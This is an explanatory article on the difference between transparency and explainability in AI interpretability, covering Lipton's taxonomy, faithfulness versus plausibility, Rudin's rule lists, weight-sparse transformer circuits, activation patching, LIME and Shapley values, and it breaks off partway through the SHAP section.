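# Transparency and explainability in AI interpretability: the distinction, its limits and its bearing on alignment

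## What transparency and explainability mean

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to make models understandable to people, and it has two aims, transparency and explainability. Transparency is knowledge of how a model computes its outputs, which researchers gain by examining the model's internals or by building the model so that people can follow its steps. Explainability is the capacity to give people an understandable account of a model's outputs, whether or not the account describes the mechanism, the chain of internal steps that caused the output. Suppose a bank's credit model refuses an applicant. The bank has transparency if it can trace the arithmetic that led to the refusal, and explainability if it can send the applicant a letter listing likely reasons, which may or may not match the arithmetic.

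The difference matters a great deal for neural networks, the kind of model behind today's AI systems, because nobody writes the steps they follow, but little for a program written line by line, where the code already sets out the steps.

### Neural networks and black boxes

A neural network is a large formula arranged in layers, each containing many units called neurons. A neuron takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a fixed number, adds up the results and passes on the total, often after an adjustment such as replacing a negative total with zero. The fixed multipliers are the weights, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as the strengths of the connections between neurons. The number a neuron passes on is its activation. With weights of 0.5 and −2, a neuron that receives the inputs 4 and 0.5 has an activation of 0.5 × 4 − 2 × 0.5 = 1. Activations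 change with the input, while the weights stay the same until someone trains the model further.

A language model converts the words it receives into activations, which it then uses to produce its output. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes activations as long lists of numbers that researchers cannot easily decode. Some patterns in them represent recognisable things, and researchers call these patterns features. In a network that processes images, for example, the first layers might detect edges and simple shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces. A circuit is a set of connected features or neurons that together carry out one step of a computation. A model's internal state is whatever its activations represent at a given moment, such as a concept or a plan.

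Training sets the weights. The network processes an example, an algorithm measures the error in the output and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, and the cycle repeats over up to trillions of examples. For a language model, this first stage produces a base model, which predicts text. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, partly by rewarding the outputs that developers want. During training, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, which let researchers see what changed and when. The *Model Card for OLMo 2 1B Early Training Checkpoints*, for instance, accompanies copies of a small open language model saved every 1,000 steps over 37,000 steps of training.

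Developers therefore choose the training procedure but not the resulting behaviour. Training produces a web of billions of connections too dense for anyone to decipher easily, according to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025). Researchers call such a model a black box. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) uses the term both for functions too complicated for any human to comprehend and for functions that a company keeps secret. Publishing a model ends the secrecy but doesn't make the model any simpler. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can print out every weight and activation and still not know why it gave the answer it gave. Opacity also depends on the observer, as *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) points out, so a model that its developers can follow may remain a black box to a doctor who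 relies on it.

### Lipton's division

The standard division of the subject comes from *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016). Lipton complained that papers routinely called their models interpretable without saying what they meant. He was writing about supervised learning, in which a model learns to predict known labels. The usual measures of success use only the predictions and the correct answers, so people who also ask for an interpretation must want something those measures leave out. For example, an employer may want a hiring algorithm to be lawful and ethical, but neither is easy to express as a number for the algorithm to maximise.

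Lipton sorts the proposed remedies by the question they address, but notes that the division is "not absolute". Transparency concerns how the model works and has three levels.

The strictest is simulatability, which applies to the whole model. A model is simulatable if a person could take the input and the parameters (the weights, in a neural network) and work through every calculation to the prediction in a reasonable time. This depends more on the model's size than on its type. A person could easily simulate a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, if it had five inputs, but not if it had fifty thousand. Lipton therefore denies that linear models, rule lists or decision trees are inherently interpretable, since a compact neural network may be easier to follow than an unwieldy example of any of them. In a decision tree, the path from root to leaf for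 any one case may be short even when the whole tree is enormous, so a person could check a single prediction without understanding the full model.

Decomposability requires each part of a model, including every input, parameter and calculation, to have an intuitive meaning of its own. For example, a branch of a decision tree might represent "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". This requirement rules out models whose inputs are anonymous or heavily engineered. Even when each part has an obvious interpretation, that interpretation can be fragile. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy and weakened immunity, even though the effect of vaccination itself is the same.

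Algorithmic transparency concerns the training algorithm rather than the trained model. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that training will settle on a single solution, even on unseen data. No such guarantee exists for deep neural networks. A model can have algorithmic transparency without the other two levels of transparency. For example, the training procedure for a linear model with a million inputs is well understood, but no person could simulate the model. Conversely, someone could work through a network of three neurons by hand without having any theorem about what another round of training would produce.

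Post-hoc explanation extracts further useful information from a finished model, often without showing precisely how the model works. Lipton lists four common kinds.

- Verbal explanations come from a second model that produces text about the first. In one system a program learned to choose actions in a game, and another learned to describe the strategy by imitating explanations that human players had given. The descriptions might sound right without being an accurate account of the program's choices.
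- Visualisations turn what a network has learned into pictures. Researchers altered an image so as to strengthen chosen activations in an image classifier, and dog faces appeared all over it, probably because the training set held so many animals.
- Local explanations cover the neighbourhood of one input. A saliency map highlights the pixels whose alteration would most affect the output. Another method fits a simple linear model to the complex model's behaviour around a single case. Neither promises anything further afield, and a shift of one pixel can yield a very different saliency map.
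- Explanations by example point to similar cases. A network classifies a tumour as malignant, and the software retrieves the earlier tumours whose activations lie closest to it.

Explaining a model after the fact is attractive in practice because developers can keep their most accurate model, however opaque. People also explain their decisions without anyone being able to trace the workings of their brains, and the process that produces a decision may differ from the one that produces the explanation. Lipton draws a warning from this comparison, because some admissions officers and employers have cited "leadership" or "originality" for decisions that were really based on race or sex. Developers who tune explanations until users are satisfied may likewise produce accounts that are plausible but misleading.

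### Faithfulness and plausibility

That worry calls for two separate standards for judging an explanation, and researchers still use the definitions that Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) gave in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either without the other, and *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats plausibility as independent of whether the model was right. The dangerous combination is high plausibility with low faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation, and mistakes that explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

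Asking people whether an explanation looks right measures only its plausibility, because people who need the explanation don't already know how the model reasoned. Checking whether the explanation helps people make better decisions doesn't show that it is accurate either. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented system that highlights words in a text. The system highlights random meaningful words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions improve, even though none of the highlights accurately describe what the model used.

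Faithfulness is a matter of degree, because any explanation simplifies and will differ from what the model does on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore propose asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for a particular task or region of inputs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts both the definitions and this graded standard. The standard also applies to transparency, so a developer's claim that a model is inherently interpretable needs the same testing as any post-hoc explanation.

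### Two loan models

A small example shows how the ideas fit together. A bank has two models for deciding on loans. Each receives two facts about an applicant: income (1 if high, 0 if low) and postcode (1 for the north of the city, 0 for the south). Both compute a score by the formula

score = *w* × income + (1 − *w*) × postcode

and approve the loan if the score exceeds one half. In the first model *w* is 1, so only income counts. In the second *w* is 0, so only postcode counts.

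Suppose that in the bank's records every high earner lived in the north and every low earner in the south. Income and postcode then always have the same value, and the score equals that value whatever *w* is. The two models give the same score in every past case, so studying those cases cannot show which model is which.

| Applicant | Income model | Postcode model | In the records? |
|---|---|---|---|
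| High income, north | Approve | Approve | Yes |
| Low income, south | Refuse | Refuse | Yes |
| High income, south | Approve | Refuse | No |
| Low income, north | Refuse | Approve | No |

The explanation "refused because of low income" fits every refusal in both sets of records, so it is equally plausible for both models, but it is faithful only to the income model. The weights show the difference directly, since they are 1 and 0 in one model and 0 and 1 in the other. Testing both models on an applicant with a high income and a southern address would also reveal it, because one would approve the applicant and the other would refuse. But the tester has to think of trying that combination, which becomes harder as inputs are added. Two yes-or-no inputs allow four possible applicants, and thirty allow more than a billion. Inspecting the weights also becomes harder in larger models, which can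 have billions of them.

Standard explanation methods can run into this problem. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) examines Shapley values, a technique from game theory that divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs. The method reveals the inputs one at a time, records how much the expected output changes at each step, and averages over all possible orders. The result depends on what the method assumes about the inputs not yet revealed. The "observational" version fills them in from the correlations in the data, while the "interventional" version breaks those correlations.

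The two versions give different results for a refused applicant at a bank where half the past applicants had high incomes. The average score is 0.5 and this applicant's is 0, so income and postcode must share a shortfall of 0.5. In the observational version, income and postcode each reveal the other, so whichever comes first is assigned the whole shortfall. Averaging over the two orders gives each input 0.25, and the bank receives the same explanation for both models. The interventional version assigns the full 0.5 to the input the model uses and nothing to the other. It does this by scoring invented applicants whose income and postcode do not match, which amounts to running the missing test.

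The effect appears in real data. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model, without body mass index, to predict death within five years from the health records of 25,535 people. The observational version still credited body mass index, because it correlates with inputs the model used. In a second experiment, on real loan data, they changed hypothetical applicants' details in the order each version ranked them. Following the interventional ranking reduced the predicted risk of default much more. The observational version did better when the aim was to learn about the world, in this case by finding which genes had determined a simulated drug response. Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on whether someone wants to understand the model, as a refused borrower would, or the data.

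The loan example also shows how a correct explanation can fail a common test of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg found that much of the literature assumes that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, which implies that a faithful method must give identical explanations for models with the same predictions. The loan models' predictions differ when all four possible applicants are considered, so the test correctly treats the models as different. But their predictions match on the bank's records, so if the test used only those records, a method that correctly reported "income" for one model and "postcode" for the other would fail.

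### Rival vocabularies

Few of these terms have settled meanings. Rudin calls a model "interpretable" if its designers constrained its form so that people can follow it, and "explainable" if it is a black box and a second model was built afterwards to imitate it. The second model may make the same predictions in a different way. For example, where criminal history and age correlate with race, a rule that uses race could reproduce the output of a model that never uses it. Rudin prefers not to call such imitations explanations, and argues for interpretable models wherever the stakes are high.

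This distinction classifies some research in the opposite way from Lipton's question. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out the mechanisms of trained neural networks from their weights and activations. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, including Rudin, classify it as post-hoc explainability in *Position* (2026), because it begins after training with a model that nobody designed to be legible. Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu instead contrast mechanistic methods with post-hoc ones in *Interpretability as Alignment* (2025). The research aims to find out how the model works, so by that measure it belongs to transparency, and only its timing is post-hoc.

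Other writers make no distinction. In *GFGE*, Zhong (2026) finds three positions in the literature: that interpretable models are explainable by default, that explainable models are interpretable by default, and that "interpretable" and "explainable" mean the same thing. Jacovi and Goldberg use the terms interchangeably, as did 7 of the 15 practitioners and researchers interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025). Formal definitions are also scarce. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to review 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024, and only 11% formally defined what their explanations were supposed to achieve.

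In law and policy, "transparency" has a further sense, for which "disclosure" is the clearer word. Mittelstadt's *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* uses "transparency" only for information about how an organisation designed, tested and governs a system, and "interpretability" for questions about how the system functions. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026) counts a language model as transparent when its parameters are public and users can observe features such as the filters around it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also means disclosure when it criticises companies for limited transparency about training data. Disclosure in this sense does not guarantee understanding, since a company can publish every weight of a model that nobody understands. A laboratory can also work out one of its model's circuits without disclosing what it found.

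## The case for looking inside the model

An explanation of a model's outputs can fit every past case and still misdescribe how the model works. For example, "refused because of low income" fit the past decisions of the loan model, which used only postcodes. People can avoid this problem by building a model whose steps a person can follow, or by working out the mechanism of an already trained network from its weights and activations.

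### Building models that people can follow

Rudin argues for using models that are interpretable from the start, instead of explaining a black box with a simpler model that imitates it. If the imitation matched the black box on every input, the developer could use it instead. Otherwise, it is wrong about the black box on some inputs, and the reader of the explanation doesn't know which ones. If the two models agree 90% of the time, the explanation is wrong in about one case in ten, and a judge considering a single defendant can't tell whether this is one of those cases.

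Rudin warns that an imitation can rely on race when the original does not. This warning applies to a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the fitted model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of also depending on race, beyond age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not use race directly.

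The argument applies to explanations that are predictive models. A narrower statement, such as "this model never uses the applicant's postcode", can be true for every input and still not let anyone reproduce a prediction. Rudin objects that partial accounts often omit too much. For one photograph, the saliency maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" highlighted almost the same pixels, so they showed which parts of the image mattered but not how the network used them.

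For predicting arrests, Rudin offers a complete model that fits in four lines:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The CORELS algorithm found these rules in data from Broward County, Florida, where they are about as accurate as COMPAS. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries, and the mistakes are independent, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 0.73). The rule list uses three facts, so about 3% of its forms will contain an error.

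However, the comparison with COMPAS is weak evidence about neural networks. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin thinks it would be interpretable if the company published it. The comparison does show that secrecy didn't make COMPAS more accurate. More relevant evidence is that standard machine learning methods also did about as well as interpretable ones at predicting arrests, under many definitions of reoffending.

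CORELS chooses the list of rules that minimises

fraction of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ sets the price of complexity. With λ at 0.01, an extra rule must reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be worth including. Finding the best list is a hard computational problem in general, but CORELS solved it for the Broward County data in under a minute, using theorems that rule out most candidates without testing them.

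Rudin's explanation for why such a short list can do so well is that data are finite, and many models will fit a finite set of records almost equally well. Rudin calls all the models within a chosen margin of the best accuracy the Rashomon set. Quite different algorithms often reach similar accuracy on the same data, which suggests that the set is often large. If it is large and varied enough, it probably contains a simple model.

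That last step is probabilistic. Daniel Filan, an alignment researcher, cited the same idea in *An analytic perspective on AI alignment* (2020). A critic replied that one might as well infer that some professional basketball players are short because there are so many of them. Filan pointed out that one player had been 1.60 metres tall, but conceded that the conclusion does not follow and that the argument is only suggestive.

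The best support comes from practical work, mostly on tables of data in which every column has a clear meaning. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on any fixed dataset. Being able to read the models helped the team more, because it exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from. In a 2018 competition to predict credit defaults, the organisers asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Interpretable models predicted just as well, and one won a prize.

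Images are harder, since a single pixel means nothing by itself. Rudin's colleagues added a final layer to an image classifier that compares parts of a picture with parts of training pictures, such as the head of a typical clay-coloured sparrow. The classifier adds up the weighted similarities to reach its answer, so the comparisons are part of the calculation. It was about as accurate as the original network, but the layers that measure similarity are still an ordinary neural network. Filan's critic cited a less encouraging result from an attempt to train networks that small decision trees could imitate. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1, the neural network scored about 0.95 at recognising consonants such as "p" and "t" in recordings, and the decision tree scored about 0.75.

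Language models are even further from Rudin's examples, because nobody knows of a rule list or short formula that can write a paragraph or complete a computer program. Anyone who wants a language model with steps people can follow therefore has to start from something much more complicated. This doesn't refute the case for using the rule list in court.

### Language models made mostly of zeros

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained language models that have the usual architecture but in which nearly all the weights are zero. A zero weight amounts to no connection, so each neuron can receive information from only a few places and pass it on to only a few others. Ordinary models are dense, meaning that almost every weight is nonzero.

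A transformer, the standard architecture for language models, keeps a list of numbers for each token (a word or part of a word), and each layer adds to those numbers. *A technical primer on mechanistic interpretability* explains that attention heads move information from one token's list to another's, and a small neural network called an MLP then does further computation on each list.

Gao and colleagues trained their transformers on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the model and set the others to zero. They started with a dense model and kept fewer weights as training went on. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero by the end.

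To find out whether this made the models easier to understand, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. One task was to close a string with a single or double quotation mark, matching the one that opened it. For each task, they used an algorithm to search for the smallest circuit that could still perform the task with every other part of the model frozen at its average activation. The circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well overall. When the researchers disabled only the circuit, performance on the task collapsed. The circuits were therefore both sufficient and necessary for these tasks.

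The circuit for closing strings is small enough to describe in full. In an early layer, a "quote detector" neuron activates at any opening quotation mark, and a "quote type" neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies the quote type to the end of the string, where the type determines which mark the model predicts. These components have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses nine of them.

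Gao and colleagues used a second circuit to predict the model's mistakes. This circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or, if the list sits inside another, with two. It produces a signal at each opening bracket and averages that signal over all the tokens so far, so a longer list dilutes it. Two opening brackets in ten tokens give an average of 0.2, but in a hundred tokens they give only 0.02, less than the 0.1 that a single bracket gives in ten. The model should therefore mistake a long nested list for a simple one, and it did, even with all its parts restored. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. This is stronger evidence than a tidy diagram, because the researchers used their account of the mechanism to find failures on new inputs.

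Sparsity greatly reduces a model's capability. For a model of fixed total size, setting more weights to zero makes its circuits simpler and its predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

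The circuits they interpreted by hand also came from tasks they had picked because they seemed simple, and each took a researcher about a day. On harder tasks, some concepts were still spread over several components that also had other functions. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) nevertheless later extended the result to individual weights, reporting that many of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can be explained on their own, unlike the weights in dense models.

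### Working out the mechanism of a trained network

The language models in everyday use are dense, so mechanistic interpretability usually has to study a network as training left it. Researchers had some early success by examining neurons one at a time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 2016 researchers had found neurons in text-processing networks that tracked quotation marks, brackets and the length of a line, although nobody had trained the networks to have them. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues began a research programme called "Circuits", which treated neural networks as features joined by understandable algorithms.

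Their best-known example is a car detector in InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. The detector is a neuron that becomes active when a car appears in its part of the picture. Its most important inputs come from neurons in the previous layer that detect windows, car bodies and wheels. The weights depend on position, so that windows near the top raise the detector's activation and windows near the bottom lower it, while wheels have the opposite effect. A simplified version, which ignores the car body, is

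car = windows at top + wheels at bottom − windows at bottom − wheels at top

with negative totals replaced by zero. An upright car scores 1 + 1 = 2. An upside-down car scores −2, which becomes 0. The window, wheel and car detectors are features, and together with the weights that connect them they form a circuit.

Few neurons correspond this clearly to one feature. In the next layer, InceptionV1 spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Researchers call this sharing of neurons superposition, and often use tools called sparse autoencoders to separate the features.

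Reading the weights in this way suggests what a component does, but a component can carry information that the rest of the network does not use. A neuron might be active at every double quotation mark without affecting the model's next word. Researchers use activation patching to test whether a component causes an output. A simplified version of the circuit for closing strings illustrates the method. The quote detector is 1 for either kind of mark, and the quote type is +1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one. The model predicts a double mark if the product of the two is positive and a single mark if it is negative.

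1. Choose two inputs that differ in one respect. Here, one string opens with a double mark and the other with a single mark.
2. Run the model on both inputs and save all the activations. The scores are +1 and −1.
3. Run the model on the double-mark input again, but replace one component's activation with the value saved from the single-mark input. Let the later layers compute as usual from the altered value.
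4. Measure how far the output has moved towards the single-mark result:

effect = (patched score − double-mark score) / (single-mark score − double-mark score)

Replacing the quote type changes the score to −1, so the effect is (−1 − 1) / (−1 − 1) = 1, and the quote type accounts for the whole difference between the two outputs. Replacing the quote detector has no effect, because its activation was 1 in both cases. But the circuit still depends on the detector, because setting it to 0 would make the score 0 and leave the model with no basis for choosing. Patching identifies the components that make the outputs for two inputs differ. To find the components that both inputs rely on, researchers also use ablation, which disables a component by setting its activation to zero or to an average value.

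Gao and colleagues used a form of patching to apply what they had learned from a sparse model to a dense one. They trained a sparse model alongside "bridges", which translate between its activations and those of an existing four-layer dense model. They then gave the models a double-quoted string, shifted the sparse model's representation of quote type towards its value for single quotes, and translated that shift into the dense model's activations. This made the dense model much more likely to predict a single quote. A similar experiment on a different task had a weaker effect, and both experiments used the same small dense model. The results are therefore only preliminary evidence that sparse models can reveal how dense ones work.

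In at least one small network, researchers have recovered an entire algorithm. Neel Nanda, who describes the work in a talk, *Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied a network trained to add numbers that wrap round like the hours on a clock. Nanda had trained it only to give correct answers, but it had learned to use trigonometry. The idea is to turn each number into an angle and add the angles. On a 12-hour clock, 9 becomes 270° and 5 becomes 150°. Their sum is 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, or 2 o'clock. The network does the addition with sines and cosines, through identities such as

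cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

Disabling the parts that this algorithm needs badly damaged the network's performance, while disabling everything else slightly improved it.

### Mechanistic transparency and the routes to it

Filan calls this kind of understanding "mechanistic transparency". The goal is tools that take a trained network and produce something like pseudocode, an outline of a program written for human readers. Developers could then understand the network's algorithm without running it. Filan wants them to be able to check a powerful system for dangerous behaviour before they deploy it, because tests during training cannot cover every situation it will meet.

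Such tools exist for very small networks. IAIFI, a US research institute for AI and fundamental physics, describes one called MIPS, which sorts a network's internal states into clusters and records how each input moves the network from one cluster to another. MIPS then searches for short formulas that reproduce these moves and writes them as Python code. It succeeded on 32 of 62 simple algorithmic tasks.

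A reader of Filan's essay asked what such knowledge adds to an ordinary explanation, and imagined a chess game between a person and a program. The person explains that they moved their queen to be more aggressive and prepare for the bishop. The program reports that it examined 918,912 moves and replies and chose the move with the smallest possible loss. Filan thought the person's answer would be more useful for finding mistakes in chess, but that the program's answer was less likely to be made up and gave a clearer idea of how to improve the method, for instance by looking more than one move ahead.

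*Transparency Trichotomy* sets out three routes to transparency, which it takes from the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger.

| Route | What developers do | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Study a network after training | Researchers identified 28 of the 64 features in InceptionV1's first layer as Gabor filters, which detect stripes at particular angles | It takes a lot of human labour and judgement |
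| Training | Reward the network for being understandable | Favouring networks that a small decision tree can imitate | The network may score well on the measure without being easier to understand |
| Architecture | Choose a form that people can follow | Rudin's rule lists | No such form competes with neural networks on the hardest tasks |

Developers can combine the routes, as Gao and colleagues did when they restricted the weights during training to make the circuits easier to inspect afterwards. Filan hoped that training for transparency would reduce performance little or not at all. Weight sparsity, at least, has not met that hope, because it requires extra computation.

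An architecture that looks legible can also mislead. In one experiment, an automated search designed an electronic circuit, something engineers normally understand completely. One logic gate had no connection to the rest, yet the circuit stopped working without it, because the design relied on physical effects that engineers don't usually consider. Labels in software can mislead too. MuZero, a program that plays board games, has a part called the "value network", but nothing in its training guarantees that this part computes only the value of a position.

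One commenter on *Transparency Trichotomy* argued that all three routes share a gap, because nobody knows what one would have to understand about a network to rule out bad behaviour. Researchers might correctly identify every filter in a network and still not notice that the filters together search for ways to reach some goal. The author agreed that the essay had made almost no progress on this problem.

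### Could anyone grasp the whole account?

Even a correct account of a large model might be too long for anyone to understand. Gao and colleagues accept that their method would produce enormous circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models. They also say that such models might do some things in ways that have no simple description.

Filan's critic illustrated this objection with a laptop. People designed laptops to be understandable and wrote textbooks about them, yet the critic, who had years of training in computer science, could not explain how one works from top to bottom. Filan replied that no single person has to. Different engineers understand different parts, others understand how the parts fit together, and between them they know enough to build and repair the machine. By this standard, a model could be transparent to its developers even though no one person could work through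 its entire calculation, as Lipton's test of simulatability requires.

The critic was not persuaded, because engineers built laptops piece by piece and understood each piece as they went, whereas a trained neural network is more like a laptop that fell from the sky. Developers could build a network in small modules and study each one before adding the next, but they would probably give up a lot of performance compared with training it all at once. The critic proposed a possible compromise, which was to train a moderately capable network in the ordinary way, work out what its modules do, and reuse them in a more capable one.

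Cost is a separate difficulty. The critic estimated in 2020 that researchers had spent about ten person-years studying a single image classifier. At $250,000 per person-year, that is $2.5 million, or 50,000 times the $50 it cost to train a comparable network. Filan expected later projects to be much cheaper, since researchers would know what to look for. Automation could also reduce the cost, but Filan would accept an interpretation produced by another machine learning system only if people had already made that system transparent and checked it.

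Developers may not need to explain a whole model. Gao and colleagues suggest training a sparse model to match a large dense one only on a narrow but important range of behaviour, such as deception or refusing harmful requests. This would leave the rest of the dense model unexplained, but it would require far less computation than matching all of its behaviour.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* describes explanations meant for an algorithm rather than a person. It treats a mechanistic explanation as a mathematical object that helps to estimate a network's average output over all possible inputs. If a detector attached to the network outputs 1 for a catastrophic action and 0 otherwise, that average is the probability of a catastrophe. The usual way to estimate it is to test random inputs, but if one input in a billion leads to catastrophe, a million tests have a 99.9%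 chance of missing every such input. An explanation of the network's structure might reveal the danger without anyone finding such an input. Developers could then act on the estimate without understanding the explanation, provided they had good reason to trust the algorithm that produced it.

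## The case for explaining outputs after the fact

Someone whose bank refuses them a loan usually wants to know whether the bank had the right information, whether they can object, and what would get them the loan next time. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, argue that an explanation should help people understand, contest or change a decision, and that it can do all three without describing the model's internal logic.

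Philosophers would call this a pragmatic view of explanation. It treats an explanation as a good answer to give to a particular audience, whereas a non-pragmatic view treats it as the correct answer to a question, whoever asks it. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018) argues for the pragmatic view in AI because the purpose is to help users understand, but says that this view needs a standard that isn't purely subjective.

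A correct account can be useless. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* gives the example of radiologists who have found a lesion in a mammogram and must decide whether to take a biopsy. Even a good saliency map only highlights the lesion they have already found. But a few reasons can help a great deal without describing the mechanism. Lipton imagines a student asking an adviser where to submit a paper. If the adviser names a conference without giving reasons, the student can't combine the advice with her own knowledge.

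*Direct Preference Optimization for Adaptive Concept-based Explanations* (2025) proposes measuring an explanation's usefulness by whether a listener can infer the model's prediction from it. But "low income" would pass this test as an explanation of the postcode model's past refusals, so an explanation can be useful in this sense without being faithful.

### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which approximates a black-box model's behavior near a single input with a model simple enough to read. LIME only needs to run the original model, so it works with any kind of model.

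Suppose a bank's model gives applicants 30 points for a high income alone, 10 for savings alone, 60 for both and 0 for neither. An applicant with both asks why they scored 60, and the bank uses LIME to explain the score.

1. Describe the input as a list of recognisable parts, each present (1) or absent (0). Here the parts are high income and savings. For a text they might be words, and for an image, patches of similar pixels.
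2. Create variations by removing some of the parts.
3. Run the black box on every variation.
4. Give more weight to variations that are closer to the original.
5. Fit a simple model, usually a short weighted sum, to the results.

In symbols, LIME chooses the simple model *g* that minimises

Σ π(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))² + Ω(*g*)

where *f* is the black box, *z* is a variation, π(*z*) is its weight and Ω(*g*) is a penalty for complexity. The weight is exp(−*D*²/σ²), where *D* is the distance from the original input and σ sets how quickly the weight falls. Ribeiro and colleagues in practice limit the number of parts that the explanation may mention.

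If all four combinations at the bank have equal weight, the best fit is

score = −5 + 40 × income + 20 × savings

which is wrong by 5 points in every case and gives this applicant 55. If σ is very small, the applicant with neither asset hardly counts, and the best fit approaches −20 + 50 × income + 30 × savings. This gives the right score of 60, but it credits each asset with 10 more points than before. The bank's model is the same in both cases, so the credit depends partly on a setting that the user of LIME chooses.

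The method has still helped people find faults. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad image classifier on 20 photographs in which all the wolves, and none of the huskies, had snow behind them. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had some training in machine learning. At first, ten students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a feature it might be using. After seeing LIME's explanations, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The same students answered both times, so a second look at the photographs may account for some of the change.

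Another experiment used a classifier that separated online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It was 94% accurate on test posts but only 57.3% accurate on web pages about the two subjects. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. A second version, trained after the researchers had removed many such words, scored lower on the test posts (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%). People with no expertise in machine learning were good at picking the better version from the explanations, while choosing by test score would have given them the worse one.

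LIME can explain an output only in terms of the parts it divides the input into. If a classifier labels photographs "retro" because they are sepia-toned, no selection of image patches will reveal the reason. LIME's weighted sum also fits poorly when the black box behaves in a complicated way even close to the original input.

### Shapley values

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, offer a principled way to choose the numbers. Their method, SHAP, uses the Shapley values that appeared earlier in the comparison of two loan models. The credit for input *i* is

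φ*ᵢ* = Σ [|*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*!] × [*f*(*S* with *i*) − *f*(*S*)]

where *M* is the number of inputs, the sum covers every set *S* of the other inputs, and |*S*| is the size of that set. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*. The formula therefore gives the average amount that *i* adds when someone reveals the inputs in a random order. The bank's two inputs have two possible orders.

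| Order | Points income adds | Points savings add |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 30 | 60 − 30 = 30 |
| Savings first | 60 − 10 = 50 | 10 |
| Average | 40 | 20 |

The credits add up to the full score of 60. Separately, the two assets would add 30 and 10 points, or 40 in total. Having both adds another 20, which the method splits equally between them.

Lundberg and Lee show that, among explanations that take the form of a sum, only Shapley values have three properties:

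- Local accuracy: the credits, plus a baseline, add up to the model's output.
- Missingness: an absent input receives no credit.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its credit does not fall.

LIME's equally weighted sum gave 55 instead of 60, so it lacks local accuracy. Lundberg and Lee also found a set of weights that makes the same fitting procedure produce Shapley values. These weights force the sum to match the model's score exactly when all the inputs are present and when none are. In the bank example, the baseline must then be 0 and the two credits must add up to 60. Credits of 40 and 20 fit the remaining scores, 30 and 10, most closely.

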